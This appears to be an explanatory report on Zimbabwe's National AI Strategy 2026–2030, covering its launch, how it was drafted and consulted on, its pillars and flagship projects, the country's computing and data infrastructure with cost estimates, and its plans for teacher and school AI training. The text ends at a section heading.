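# Zimbabwe's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030

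## How Zimbabwe came to launch an AI strategy in March 2026

Zimbabwe's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030 is the country's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that learn patterns from data and use them to make predictions, sort information or produce text and images. The plan covers computing equipment, data, skills, the use of AI in the economy and government, and the rules governing these areas. The Ministry of Information Communication Technology, Postal and Courier Services (the ICT ministry) leads it. Cabinet approved it as government policy in October 2025, but it is not an Act of Parliament and has no legal force of its own.

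President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the strategy on 13 March 2026 at the New Parliament Building in Mount Hampden, outside the capital, Harare. The ICT minister, Tatenda Mavetera, spoke at the event, as did Edward Kallon, the United Nations' Resident and Humanitarian Coordinator in Zimbabwe. The strategy is 73 pages long, according to *Strategy without statute*, a review in Business Times.

### The case made at the launch

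According to Zimbabwe Now's *Zimbabwe Launches National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, President Mnangagwa told the audience that Zimbabwe had a duty to adopt AI for modernisation, industrialisation and growth, and that it urgently needed more capacity in "digital architecture and sovereignty". Sovereignty here means national control over the computers, data and software on which AI systems run, which the strategy calls computational sovereignty. Mnangagwa is blunter in his foreword to the strategy. Murwira's *Zimbabwe's Algorithm of Empowerment*, published in the state-controlled Herald, quotes him as writing that the strategy "is not about importing foreign solutions" and that Zimbabwe should build AI that works in its own languages. According to iAfrica, the economic aim is to move from dependence on natural resources to a knowledge-driven economy, with Zimbabwe as a regional AI hub.

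President Mnangagwa promised public projects in precision agriculture, medical diagnosis, mining, service delivery and the fight against corruption, and offered incentives to businesses that adopt AI. He also pointed to work already under way in Zimbabwe's innovation hubs and start-ups: chatbots that advise farmers in local languages, models that predict commodity prices, and image-recognition systems that spot crop disease early.

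Mavetera emphasised ownership, calling the document "uniquely Zimbabwean". Madzianike's *Zim unveils home‑grown National AI Strategy* reports that she also named women, young people, rural communities and people with disabilities as the groups it should bring in.

Kallon discussed competitiveness and, at more length than the other two, public trust. UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation* reports his argument that AI could help manufacturers compete in regional and global markets, and could widen access to credit and insurance so long as the models were not discriminatory or predatory. Mnangagwa had asked for AI that was fair, transparent and free from bias, under a robust legal and ethical framework. Kallon specified that such a framework would need impact assessments for high-risk systems, a way for people to seek redress, and independent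 oversight, including by civil society and universities. The account, which comes from Kallon's own organisation, presents the two men as agreeing that the project cannot succeed without trust. They did agree on that, but Kallon's proposals would require much more of the government.

### From readiness assessment to Cabinet

The work behind the strategy goes back to November 2021, when Zimbabwe adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. UNESCO also produced a companion tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which helps countries find their own gaps, according to CIPIT's *National AI Strategies for AI Governance*. UNESCO chose Zimbabwe as one of six African countries to pilot it. Chingwere's *Nation selected to pilot UNESCO AI recommendation* lists what the RAM examines: a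 country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technology and infrastructure.

*Zimbabwe Partners with UNESCO on AI Strategy* (Kassouwi, 2026) summarises the assessment report, which was published in July 2025. The problems it listed were foreign dominance and cultural imposition, loss of human autonomy, shortage of finance, weak technical infrastructure, and thin research capacity made worse by the emigration of skilled people. It proposed a comprehensive national strategy with a plan for each problem. The launch's language about sovereignty therefore came from the assessment as well as from the president's politics. Beaullah Chirume, the ICT ministry's top civil servant, had sounded more confident in June 2025. *Zim among six African nations piloting UNESCO AI ethics tool*, Makonese's report for the state broadcaster, has Chirume saying that with its universities,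 graduates and start-ups Zimbabwe was ready to develop its own AI tools.

Accounts differ slightly on what Cabinet did with the report. Made writes in *Govt unveils national AI strategy* that Cabinet approved it in June 2025, while Chingwere quotes the information minister, Jenfan Muswere, as saying that Cabinet had "considered and noted" it. Noting a report commits ministers to less than approving it, but the difference mattered little because the assessment was a non-binding study.

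In July 2025, Chirume described a draft as nearly complete, with a first meeting of local AI experts due in early August and wider public consultation to follow (Msonza 2025, *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, a country study for the digital-rights group CIPESA). Mavetera then announced at a summit in Victoria Falls that a second draft was ready. Southern Eye's *Zimbabwe to launch AI policy to accelerate adoption* quotes her as saying that the launch had to wait for talks with stakeholders. CADE's *Zimbabwe to launch national AI policy by October to boost digital sovereignty* gives the target launch date as 1 October 2025.

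Three national consultations followed, in Harare on 28 August, Bulawayo on 9 September and Masvingo on 11 September. In *Consultations continue as Zim develops national AI framework*, Dube calls the Bulawayo meeting part of a "validation workshop" and mentions earlier sessions in Harare and in Kadoma, a town south-west of the capital. "Validation" is probably the right word, because officials had written two drafts before these meetings opened, and Muswere announced Cabinet's decision at a press briefing on 14 October, thirty-three days after the Masvingo session. That schedule left time for corrections and additions but much less for a change of direction.

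Zimbabwe Now's *Govt Launches National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* treated that October briefing as the launch, which is one reason dates for the strategy vary. That week, Mavetera said the strategy's purpose was economic growth, innovation and data sovereignty, with responsible management of risk (Mushonga, 2025, *Zimbabwe cabinet greenlights AI strategy*). The ceremony came five months later. The text seems to have circulated for part of that time. A machine-readable version of the Government of Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on the StratML site gives a publication date of 13 January 2026 and points to a copy held by Veritas Zimbabwe, a legal information group. ChatGPT produced that version from the original, so the date needs some caution.

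### Who took part

The government says a broad range of groups took part in developing the strategy. *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) lists ministries, the Office of the President and Cabinet, universities, companies, civil society organisations, representatives of Zimbabweans abroad and development partners. This is an entry from a national contact point in the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Mavetera added farmers, health workers, entrepreneurs and teachers. Murwira's *President hails AI as catalyst for modernisation, launches Zimbabwe National AI Strategy* reports that Mnangagwa credited the readiness assessment with bringing in a cross-section of views.

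*UNESCO Commits to Supporting Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy Implementation* (Siziba, 2025) reports that Al Min Yusaph, UNESCO's representative at the Bulawayo meeting, praised the process as inclusive. UNESCO was a partner in that process, having supplied the assessment method and helped with the strategy. Neither Mavetera nor the OECD entry gave attendance figures or identified any changes to the strategy's text that resulted from the meetings.

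Msonza's study is the main evidence on the other side. Its interviewees complained of limited engagement and asked for open consultation with the people whom AI would affect most, and one warned against a "top-down" or "borrowed" strategy. Msonza adds that women, rural youth and people with disabilities are often absent from discussions of AI in Zimbabwe. The study is limited as evidence on this strategy because it drew on nine interviews, and the dated ones took place in July and at the start of August 2025, before the three national meetings. It supports a narrower complaint, that the drafting was well advanced before outsiders had much say.

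Another reason for doubt is that all three consultations took place in cities, in a country where much of the population is rural and where travel and mobile data are expensive relative to incomes. The StratML rendering also lists fifteen universities and colleges, the chambers of industry, commerce and mines, and the bankers' association as contributors, but no farmers' union, trade union or disability organisation. ChatGPT may have dropped names from that list, so these absences are only tentative evidence. After the launch, Evans Sagomba, a Zimbabwean AI ethics researcher who had broadly welcomed the strategy, still thought the public needed to be brought in. His article *Time to bring people into AI strategy conversation* calls the document comprehensive but dense, written in the language of "frameworks" and "enablers".

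### Where the country started from

About 38% of Zimbabweans used the internet in 2023, and about 62% had access to electricity. Internet use had barely changed by January 2025, when Msonza puts it at 6.45 million people, or 38.4% of the population. There were 15.2 million active mobile connections at that time, equal to 90.6% of the population, and about 93% of them were 3G or better. Some people have more than one SIM card, so the share with a phone is lower, but the gap between phone ownership and internet use is still wide enough to suggest that coverage is only part of the problem.

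Price also limits access. Msonza reports that the price of a gigabyte of mobile data fell from $43.75 in 2023 to $3–4 in 2024, but elsewhere in the same study puts it at up to $5–10 on the main networks. Even $3 is a serious expense for a poor household, and a decent entry-level smartphone costs about $69. Donald Nyarota, a media consultant Msonza interviewed, said that without affordable access, AI deepens existing divides.

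International rankings put Zimbabwe near the bottom of most tables:

| Index | Zimbabwe's position |
|---|---|
| UN E-Government Development Index, 2024 | 149th of 193 |
| Global Innovation Index, 2025 | 129th of 139 |
| Network Readiness Index, 2025 | 118th of 127 |

Kassouwi gives Zimbabwe's score on the e-government index as 0.4481 out of 1, against a world average of 0.6382. The index rates countries on online public services, telecoms and the skills of the population. Network Readiness Index's *Zimbabwe* (2025), which covers how well the country uses digital technology, lists people as its main strength. The country had most room to improve in impact, which covers technology's effects on the economy and society. The strength in people fits the OECD entry, which counts high literacy among the national strengths the strategy builds on. These indices overlap in what they measure, so the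 three low ranks are not independent findings.

Fragmented government systems are a separate difficulty. UNCTAD's *Zimbabwe*, a study of the country's readiness for e-commerce by the UN's trade and development body, found that they made it harder to combine data and deliver services online. AI tools for public administration need data from several offices at once, so this fragmentation directly affects what the strategy can do.

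While the strategy was moving through government, *Bridging the readiness gap* (2025) examined Zimbabwe's capacity for AI through semi-structured interviews with 45 people from the public and private sectors, sorting their answers by theme. The study covered five dimensions, including digital infrastructure, policy coherence, institutional capacity and the preparedness of individual sectors. It drew on two theories. Developmental State Theory attributes growth to a capable state that steers investment and industry. Critical Technological Constructivism holds that social and political forces shape technology, and so gives a country's institutions as much weight as its equipment.

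The study found a readiness gap between Zimbabwe's present capacity and what it would need to use AI for economic development. The researchers chose interviewees for their knowledge and described the work as exploratory. Such interviews can identify obstacles and show how officials and business people understand them, but cannot show how common each obstacle is across the country. The study was published on 28 November 2025, six weeks after Cabinet's decision, so it is more a check on the strategy's assumptions than a source for them.

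### What the document contains

The strategy falls under two broader plans. Vision 2030 is the government's plan to make Zimbabwe an upper-middle-income economy by 2030. National Development Strategy 2, which covers 2026–2030, is the second of two five-year economic plans for reaching that goal.

The strategy's ethical basis is Ubuntu, a southern African tradition that grounds a person's humanity in relations with others and is often rendered as "I am because we are". In the foreword, Mnangagwa ties Ubuntu to shared humanity and interconnectedness, and pairs it with a favourite maxim, that a nation is built by its own citizens. Under Ubuntu, officials would judge an AI system by its effects on the community and on people's relationships, as well as on the individual user.

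*Implications of Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression* (2026), by the media-freedom advocacy group MISA Zimbabwe, identifies three objectives in the strategy. The first is to use AI in agriculture, health care, mining, public administration and finance. The second is to make Zimbabwe a sovereign AI actor that controls its own data and systems. The third is to base AI development on Ubuntu and on Heritage-Based Education 5.0, the national education doctrine under which universities should produce goods and inventions as well as graduates.

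Six areas of work, or pillars, follow from these objectives. The names below are those in the OECD entry.

| Pillar | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI Talent and Capacity Development | AI literacy from primary school to university, specialist training, and ties with skilled Zimbabweans abroad |
| AI Infrastructure and Computational Sovereignty | Powerful computers, data centres, data platforms and internet connections |
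| AI Adoption and Service Transformation | Use of AI in industry and in public services |
| AI Governance, Ethics and Regulatory Framework | Laws, ethical safeguards and the bodies that apply them |
| AI Research, Development and Innovation | Research capacity and the growth of home-made products |
| Strategic International Collaboration and Diplomacy | Work with other governments and international organisations |

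Several reports of the launch list only four of the strategy's six areas. Murwira's account of the document and *Zimbabwe Targets AI-Driven Growth Under New National Strategy* (Kassouwi, 2026) both leave out research and international collaboration. Mavetera listed all six in her speech.

Eight principles are supposed to guide the work under every pillar. MISA Zimbabwe gives their names, and in plain words they come to this:

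- Human-centric and ethical AI: people's dignity and welfare come before the technology.
- Transparency and data sovereignty: the public can find out how systems work, and the country keeps control of its data.
- Safety and data security: systems do not injure their users or leak their information.
- Inclusivity and non-discrimination: no group loses out because of who its members are or where they live.
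- Availability and accessibility: AI services exist in forms that people can reach and use.
- Collaboration and cooperation: government, universities, business and civil society share the work.
- Innovation and co-creation: developers design new tools together with the people who will use them.
- A local-first, developmental-centric approach: Zimbabwe's own needs and makers take priority.

Most of these could appear in any national AI strategy. The second is more unusual because it combines two aims, and a government can meet one without the other. It may keep all its data inside the country and still tell citizens very little about how it uses that data.

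The most concrete part of the document is a set of five flagship initiatives on pages 40 and 41. Sagomba, in *Unpacking the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a column for the Herald, explains them one by one:

- The AI Grand Challenge is a national competition, open to anyone from schoolchildren to start-ups, that rewards AI solutions to public problems with money, mentoring and publicity.
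- Project Pangolin, formally the National AI and Data Platform, would bring health, farming, education and other data into one secure national system. The pangolin, a shy animal with armoured scales, stands for protection.
- Nzwisiso.ai, from the Shona word for understanding, is a campaign to explain AI and people's rights over their data through radio, television, schools and community meetings.
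- The Innovation Crucible is a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms and universities test AI products under supervision before the full weight of regulation applies to them.
- The Mugove Fund, or Isabelo Fund in Ndebele, would finance start-ups, research and community projects. Both words mean a share or contribution.

Sagomba sees the five as a chain: the competition produces ideas, the sandbox tests them, the data platform supplies their data, the campaign explains them to the public and the fund pays for them. The design is attractive, but a delay in the data platform or the fund would hold up the rest. Sagomba also questions whether the competition will reach rural schools, whether the campaign will reach people without internet access, and whether the fund can avoid favouritism.

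Mavetera promised at the launch that all five would begin within the first 18 months, or by September 2027 if counted from the ceremony.

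## Computing centres and the national data platform

To control its own data and have AI that works in its own languages, Zimbabwe needs equipment and datasets that it mostly does not have yet. The strategy covers these under its second pillar, AI Infrastructure and Computational Sovereignty. Such sovereignty can be partial, because an AI service has several layers and a country can own some while depending on foreigners for others. A chatbot that answers farmers in Shona needs chips to run on, a building to house them, electricity, a network that reaches the farmer's phone, Shona text and recordings to learn from, and the model itself.

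| Layer | What Zimbabwe could own | What it would still buy abroad | What the strategy includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The machines, once paid for | Processors, spare parts and every new generation | High-performance computing for AI |
| Data centres | Land, buildings and the operating company | Cooling plant, generators, switchgear | Centres built to the Tier IV standard |
| Electricity | Power stations and solar farms | Panels, batteries, diesel | No separate objective in the StratML version |
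| Networks | Fibre and masts inside the country | Routers, satellite capacity, routes to the sea through neighbouring countries | Secure and inclusive connectivity |
| Datasets | Public records, maps, language recordings | Some software and foreign-language text | A shared platform, open data, common standards |
| Models | Models trained or adapted at home | Large general models to start from | AI that speaks local languages |

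Despite the gap in the electricity row, the Government of Zimbabwe's original text may deal with power elsewhere. ChatGPT's StratML version of it divides the pillar into compute, connectivity, data, facilities and sovereignty. At the launch, according to UN Zimbabwe, Kallon said AI needed "reliable, sustainable energy" and offered UN help with pilot investments in renewables.

Owning the hardware in the first row would give Zimbabwe the least independence, because it would still need Nvidia to replace an Nvidia processor after four or five years. Datasets are nearly the opposite case, since they are comparatively cheap and no foreign company is likely to collect Zimbabwe's clinic records or Tonga speech on the country's behalf.

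### The existing computing centre

The Zimbabwe Centre for High Performance Computing has operated at the University of Zimbabwe in Harare since 2015, so this part of the strategy is about using and enlarging an existing facility. The Chinese company Inspur installed the first machine, and a $5.4 million Chinese government loan paid for it, according to Techzim's *Zimbabwe’s first supercomputer*. The machine's peak speed was 36 teraflops, or 36 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Feldman (2018), in *Zimbabwe to Deploy 300-Teraflop Supercomputer from Inspur*, ranked it second in Africa, behind South Africa's 1,400-teraflop Lengau, and reported plans for a successor of more than 300 teraflops.

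The successor, a Chinese-aided second phase, arrived in 2024. Muchemwa's *Govt Launches Landmark High Performance Computing Centre in Strategic China–Zim Alliance* describes the ceremony at which President Mnangagwa formally accepted it. TechAfrica News' *Zimbabwe Announces Major Initiatives, National Strategy Set for October 2025* (2025) lists the second phase's launch among the announcements of August 2025, seven months before the strategy's launch.

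Official figures for the new centre's speed do not agree. Nyeve's *National AI Strategy crafting finalised* reports that Mavetera told a summit in Victoria Falls that the centre had a capacity of 559 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops, so the new machine would be about 15,500 times as fast as the old one, which ran at 36 teraflops. But Bulawayo24's *Mnangagwa commissions high-performance computing centre* says it processes data 15 times faster, which would be 540 teraflops. The real figure is almost certainly 559 teraflops, misreported as petaflops. Techzim makes the same mistake with China's Tianhe-2, crediting it with 33,867 petaflops, a thousand times too many. At 559 teraflops, the centre would be about 40% as fast as Lengau was in 2018.

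This measure is a poor guide to how well a machine handles AI work, which runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The first machine consisted mainly of 100 servers with ordinary processors.

The centre today mostly hosts data and makes maps. In Chidakwa's *Supercomputer to drive innovation, development*, Fanuel Tagwira, the top civil servant for higher education, lists electronic health records, "smart policing" and satellite data among its services. Its users have also built a national map of schools, clinics, boreholes and chiefs' homesteads, and the environment ministry uses the machine to map wetlands. The government therefore already has staff who run shared computers for several ministries, though none of this work requires a large AI cluster.

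### Data centres and their electricity

The strategy commits the government to data centres of Tier IV standard. The Uptime Institute, an industry body that certifies data centres, defines the tiers, which measure reliability rather than computing power. In a Tier III centre, engineers can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service for maintenance without switching off the computers. A Tier IV centre must also keep running when any single piece of equipment fails unexpectedly, which requires duplicate systems in separate compartments. Tier IV is usually associated with 99.995% availability, or about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

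The standard treats on-site generators, rather than the public grid, as the dependable source of power. A Tier IV centre can therefore work in a country with frequent power cuts, though its owner must pay for the generators, fuel and duplicate equipment. Tashinga Magaya's review in Business Times puts the cost of construction at tens of millions of US dollars, excluding staffing and power, and notes that the strategy gives no figure for capital costs.

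The government can build on an existing National Data Centre in Harare. According to CITE, a Zimbabwean news organisation that tracks official promises, work on the centre began in 2018 and was reportedly 95% complete in early 2019, and Mnangagwa later commissioned it to centralise government services. Mavetera said in 2025 that an upgrade to Tier IV was under way.

After the launch, Mavetera began to talk about larger facilities. Bulawayo24's *Zimbabwe set to integrate AI into school curriculum* reports that the government is "exploring" hyperscale data centres, along with more local hosting in line with the Cyber and Data Protection Act (the Data Protection Act). Hyperscale sites typically draw tens of megawatts and serve the biggest cloud companies. They need a few very large customers and a great deal of steady power, and exploring them does not commit the government to securing either.

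The most specific private plan comes from Econet Wireless, a telecoms company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. Developing Telecoms' *Zimbabwe govt leverages Econet's industrial park plan to boost AI strategy* describes a 300-hectare industrial park near Harare's airport with a new data centre, and reports that the ICT ministry said it would support the project. TechAfrica News' *Zimbabwe Unveils Plans for AI-Ready Data Center and Industrial Tech Park* (2026) adds that the site would have expanded power generation. It presents the project as the government's, although Econet's infrastructure arm had announced it the month before ICT minister Tatenda Mavetera offered support.

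### How Project Pangolin would work

Project Pangolin would combine datasets with the computing power to use them. The Habari Network's *Zimbabwe's AI Gambit* (2026) describes it as shared infrastructure for government and industry. As a hypothetical example, a university team might use it to forecast malaria outbreaks, which is close to one of the health uses Mnangagwa named at the launch.

The team needs case counts from clinics, rainfall records and population figures, each held by a different office. The national statistics agency, Zimstat, is already moving to a new open data portal that lets researchers' programs retrieve figures directly, according to Newsday's *Zimstat rolls out new data driven governance systems*. Under the strategy's open data initiative, other agencies would also open their data to AI developers, subject to privacy and security safeguards.

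Next, the datasets need a shared set of place codes and dates. If the health ministry files cases by clinic and the weather service files rainfall by station, nobody can match the two without them. ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe unveils five-year strategy for AI innovation* quotes a passage of the strategy that calls for "common data standards", which are meant to make such matching possible, and "robust data quality management". In the malaria case, quality management would mean noticing when a clinic shows no patients for February only because it sent in no forms. Zimstat already uses AI tools to validate its data and flag anomalies, so there is some local experience to draw on.

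The team would then apply for access. ITWeb Africa's account gives no rule for deciding who may see which dataset, which is the largest gap in the design. Patient records, unlike rainfall data, cannot be open to everyone, and pooling them creates further privacy risks. Mnangagwa's launch plans also included "secure data marketplaces", where holders would presumably exchange or sell data. These would need prices and a decision about who gets paid when the data describes farmers or patients.

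Finally, the platform would give the team computing power. ITWeb Africa reports that the government will introduce it gradually, and the existing centre at the University of Zimbabwe is the obvious first host. The team would produce a trained model, a forecast that health officials can use, and ideally a cleaned dataset for the next team. The strategy also includes support centres to maintain AI systems in different sectors.

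Getting agencies to hand over data may prove harder than the engineering. The strategy's entry in the OECD database, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*, lists data silos as a weakness, and agriculture shows how they form. In UN Zimbabwe's *Farmers Demand a Fair Deal in Digital Agriculture*, a speaker named Tabifor describes government, companies and donors each building a separate platform, while farmers register repeatedly and hear nothing back. Tabifor said the barrier is now trust as much as technology. A national data platform would not fix that unless the operators of the existing platforms were willing to connect to it.

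### Data in Zimbabwe's languages

Language is a major part of Mavetera's case for home-grown AI. She argued in Victoria Falls that foreign systems may not understand Shona, Ndebele or Tonga, or the society that speaks them. Home-grown systems would first need data in these languages. Khabo supports the strategy in the opinion article *Digital Ubuntu*, but objects that it has no data-collection plan for 14 of the country's 16 official languages, and proposes that universities gather the data and feed it into Project Pangolin.

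Khabo estimates that 500 hours of audio could be enough to fine-tune a speech model, which means using new examples to adjust a model someone else has trained. If each volunteer read aloud for an hour, a university would need 500 volunteers per language, plus people to check the transcripts. This is manageable for Shona but much harder for a language with few speakers. One of the 16 languages is sign language, so the team would have to record video for it.

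Fine-tuning also takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. Language data looks like the best investment under this pillar, because Zimbabwe could start collecting it before any new data centre opens, and the recordings would remain useful as models change.

### What a small national cluster would cost

Cassava Technologies, another company founded by Masiyiwa, has a $720 million programme for 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five countries. This gives a rough price of $60,000 per GPU, though it is unclear whether the sum covers servers, networking and buildings as well as chips. *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) reports that Cassava is already deploying the chips, while The Zimbabwe Mail's *Cassava Plans US$720m African AI Expansion With 12,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026) calls the expansion a plan.

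To estimate power use, we assume that each GPU draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and that cooling and electrical losses add 40%, for a total of 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. We also assume that the machines run at full load all year.

| Cluster | Cost at $60,000 per GPU | Power draw | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GPUs | $3.8 million | 0.13 MW | 1.2 GWh |
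| 256 GPUs | $15.4 million | 0.54 MW | 4.7 GWh |
| 1,024 GPUs | $61.4 million | 2.2 MW | 18.8 GWh |
| Cassava's 12,000 GPUs | $720 million | 25 MW | 221 GWh |

The middle option, 256 GPUs, would be a plausible size for a national research cluster. It could fine-tune language models and run services for ministries, but it could not train models comparable to the leading commercial ones, whose makers use clusters of 100,000 or more chips. The cluster's electricity would cost about $565,000 a year at an assumed 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

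The cost estimate could easily be off by half in either direction, though the real cost is more likely to be higher because a small buyer gets no bulk discount. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Cassava wants to raise as much as $1 billion, mostly for GPUs. If that money bought the same 12,000 chips, each would cost about $83,000 and the 256-GPU cluster about $21 million.

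The power figure is a little firmer. Cassava's joint venture in Egypt would start at 20 megawatts and might grow to 200, according to *Strive Masiyiwa’s Cassava joins Vodafone in $1 billion Egypt data-centre* (2026). The 25 megawatts given for the whole 12,000-chip programme is therefore at least the right order of magnitude. The Egyptian venture's $1 billion price can't be used as a check, because it could refer to either capacity.

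### Owning or renting

The case for such a cluster depends mainly on how heavily it would be used. A $60,000 GPU running constantly for four years costs about $2 an hour, including electricity but not staff. If researchers use it only a quarter of the time, each hour of use costs about $7. Renters pay only for the hours they use and are not left with an ageing machine.

Power cuts further raise the cost of owning a cluster. ITWeb Africa reports that outages have pushed Zimbabwe's technology and telecoms firms towards solar power and storage. Without backup, a cluster that lost power for eight hours a day would lose a third of its working time, and the capital cost of each remaining hour would rise by half. Running 256 GPUs on batteries through one such cut would take about 4.3 megawatt-hours of storage. Running them entirely on solar would take far more storage and roughly 3 megawatts of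 panels, assuming each kilowatt of panel yields 4.5 kilowatt-hours a day. The firms' experience shows that local computing is possible on an unreliable grid, but owners have to pay for backup power as well as chips.

The case for local capacity is that it gives Zimbabwe more control over its data and computing. Wanyama, writing for CIPESA, notes that the strategy favours local data infrastructure over foreign storage. A ministry that keeps health records in Harare does not need to worry about a foreign court order or a supplier cutting off service. Rented computing can also run out. Cassava's Cape Town facility is already at full capacity, Popa reports, and a Zimbabwean university would have to compete with customers from other countries for time there.

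The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues against equating sovereignty with full technological control and emphasises a state's ability to make deliberate choices while depending on others. *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an Egyptian example, a service that rents Nvidia GPUs to government bodies and businesses, so the state gets computing power without buying the chips. Cassava Technologies also advertises Nvidia's models as a locally hosted service in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

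On these numbers, renting is better for occasional heavy work such as training, while owning is easier to justify for sensitive records and services that run all day. A large government cluster would make sense only with enough users to keep it busy, which is a reason to fund data and people first.

### Progress since March 2026

Much of what officials cite as progress predates the strategy's launch. The computing centre's second phase opened in 2025, the National Data Centre is older, and Econet had already announced its park. Since March, Cassava has made the clearest additions to computing in the region. Its Egyptian service opened in September, and *Cassava supercomputer ranked 36th on TOP500 list* (Daily News, 2026) reported in October that its Cape Town machine, Mufungi (Shona for "one who thinks"), was fully operational and serving African and international customers. Zimbabweans can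 in principle rent time on it, but it is in South Africa and privately owned.

The government was still looking for investors. On 28 October Mavetera told a technology summit in Harare that ideas had to solve real problems and attract "sustainable finance" (Mupezeni, 2026, *Mavetera advocates for practical tech investment, local AI partnerships*). Smaller contracts could have gone unnoticed, because when Magaya reviewed the strategy, the government had no public dashboard showing what it had delivered. Mavetera's timetable for Project Pangolin runs to September 2027, so the project is not yet late.

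## Teaching AI skills in schools, universities and among adults

The strategy's first pillar, AI Talent and Capacity Development, is a plan to train the people needed to make use of datasets and computers. Teachers would learn about AI and bring it into their classrooms. Some of their pupils would go on to university centres or professional certificates, while a public campaign would reach adults who have left education. Scholarships and a programme for Zimbabweans abroad would help the country keep its experts or win them back.

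The numbers for teachers, centres and certificates come from *Zimbabwe Unveils National AI Strategy Focused on Local Innovation* (Amonimo, 2026), and the date for primary schools comes from Magaya's review in *Business Times*.

| Group | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1,000 "Master AI Teachers" | Unclear |
| Primary schools | AI literacy | End of 2026 |
| Universities | Two National AI Centres of Excellence | 2028 |
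| Professionals | More than 50,000 certifications | Final phase, 2029–2030 |
| Adults | Nzwisiso.ai reaches 60% | 2030 |
| Experts | Presidential AI Scholarships and "Come Home to Build" | No number or date reported |

The strategy starts with primary schools, but the university centres that could prepare specialists and teacher-trainers are not due until 2028. Until then, someone else will have to train the teachers.

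### Teachers

Amonimo lists the 1,000 master teachers between the centres, which are due by 2028, and the certificates, which are due in the final phase, so either date could apply to the teachers. Zimbabwe has about 10,000 schools, or ten for every master teacher, so the number makes sense only if a "master" trains colleagues. If each ran two courses a year for 25 colleagues, they would train 50,000 teachers a year and could cover the whole profession, roughly 140,000 people, in about three years.

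The best-documented course so far is much smaller. *Bridging the Classroom Divide* (2026), from Zimbabwe Open University, the country's distance-learning university, describes a ceremony on 29 May for the first graduates of its short course "AI for Educators". Seventy-eight graduates attended in person. More than 110 others had studied online from Rwanda, Kenya, Mozambique, Zambia, Tanzania and the United Kingdom, so only the 78 clearly add to the skills of Zimbabwe's schools. Gift Dumbarumwe, a school head in the eastern province of Manicaland, had recruited 65 people for the first group there. If those 65 are among the 78, at most 13 of the in-person graduates came from other provinces.

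The course began with computer hardware and spreadsheets and ended with software that drafts lessons. Dumbarumwe told the ceremony that planning lessons, collating marks and drawing up timetables by hand used to take the entire school holiday. Fanuel Tagwira of the higher education ministry, in a speech given on his behalf, also emphasised automated marking and faster planning, and insisted that AI would not replace teachers. These tools relieve overworked staff, but the curriculum will need teachers who can explain to a ten-year-old why a chatbot is sometimes wrong, and they will not necessarily learn that by getting one to write a lesson plan.

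Dumbarumwe also admitted to feeling left behind by students who were "always ahead digitally". Damien O'Sullivan, who heads ICDL, an international foundation that certifies computer skills, would dispute how far ahead they are. According to ICDL's *A Digital Roadmap for Zimbabwe*, he warned a meeting in Harare in March 2026 that using social media does not make young people digitally competent. ICDL makes its money from certificates, but his point is fair. At the same meeting, Mavetera promised to certify teachers across a government project covering 1,800 schools, close to a fifth of the country's schools.

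The harder problem is that there are too few teachers. Magaya notes that observers have documented shortages for over a decade, and the government does not deny them. Marimbiza (2026), in *Zim targets critical Stem teacher shortages*, reported in October that the government was moving to fill acute gaps in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) teaching, alongside nationwide skills training. A month earlier, the deputy education minister, Angeline Gata, had proposed continuous professional development. Muronzereyi (2026), in *Govt targets teaching transformation*, quotes the argument that someone who graduated 10 or 20 years ago cannot rely only on what they learned then. Such training helps teachers who are already in post, but it does not help a school that has no mathematics teacher.

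### When AI enters the classroom

According to UN Zimbabwe, President Mnangagwa spoke at the launch about turning education towards STEM, coding and data literacy from primary school upwards. Magaya reads the strategy as scheduling AI literacy in primary schools for the end of 2026. Two weeks after the launch, however, Mavetera told a business meeting in Victoria Falls that AI should be "embedded in our national curriculum starting 2027", Nyeve reports in *Government to introduce AI in schools by 2027*.

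The school year begins in January, so these dates could be only weeks apart, but the end of 2026 was a deadline for finishing and 2027 is a date for starting. The dates would be compatible if schools were to hold clubs or occasional lessons in 2026 and follow a formal syllabus later, and Mavetera did promise literacy programmes beyond the curriculum. But in August 2026 NewsDay's *Schools to go hi-tech with AI, robotics and coding* still placed the change in the future. The school year ends in early December, so the government has almost certainly missed the earlier date.

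The 2027 date is not very firm either. It came from the ICT minister, Mavetera, but the Ministry of Primary and Secondary Education is responsible for what schools teach. Mavetera said the two ministries were working together. They would need a syllabus, teaching materials and enough prepared teachers for at least the first classes. "Starting 2027" also does not specify which grades or how many schools.

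Many rural schools also have no electricity or internet connection, as UNDP's *Zimbabwe's AI Moment* pointed out in June 2025. Their pupils can still do some AI exercises, such as sorting pictures of healthy and diseased maize leaves by a rule they invent, then trying the rule on new pictures to see where it fails. This is a reasonable introduction to how an image classifier learns and goes wrong. A syllabus based on such exercises could start in any school with a willing teacher, while one that depends on computer laboratories would start in the cities. Magaya expects teaching to start in the cities, and thinks a realistic result by 2030 is a first set of programmes in selected urban secondary schools.

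### University centres and certificates

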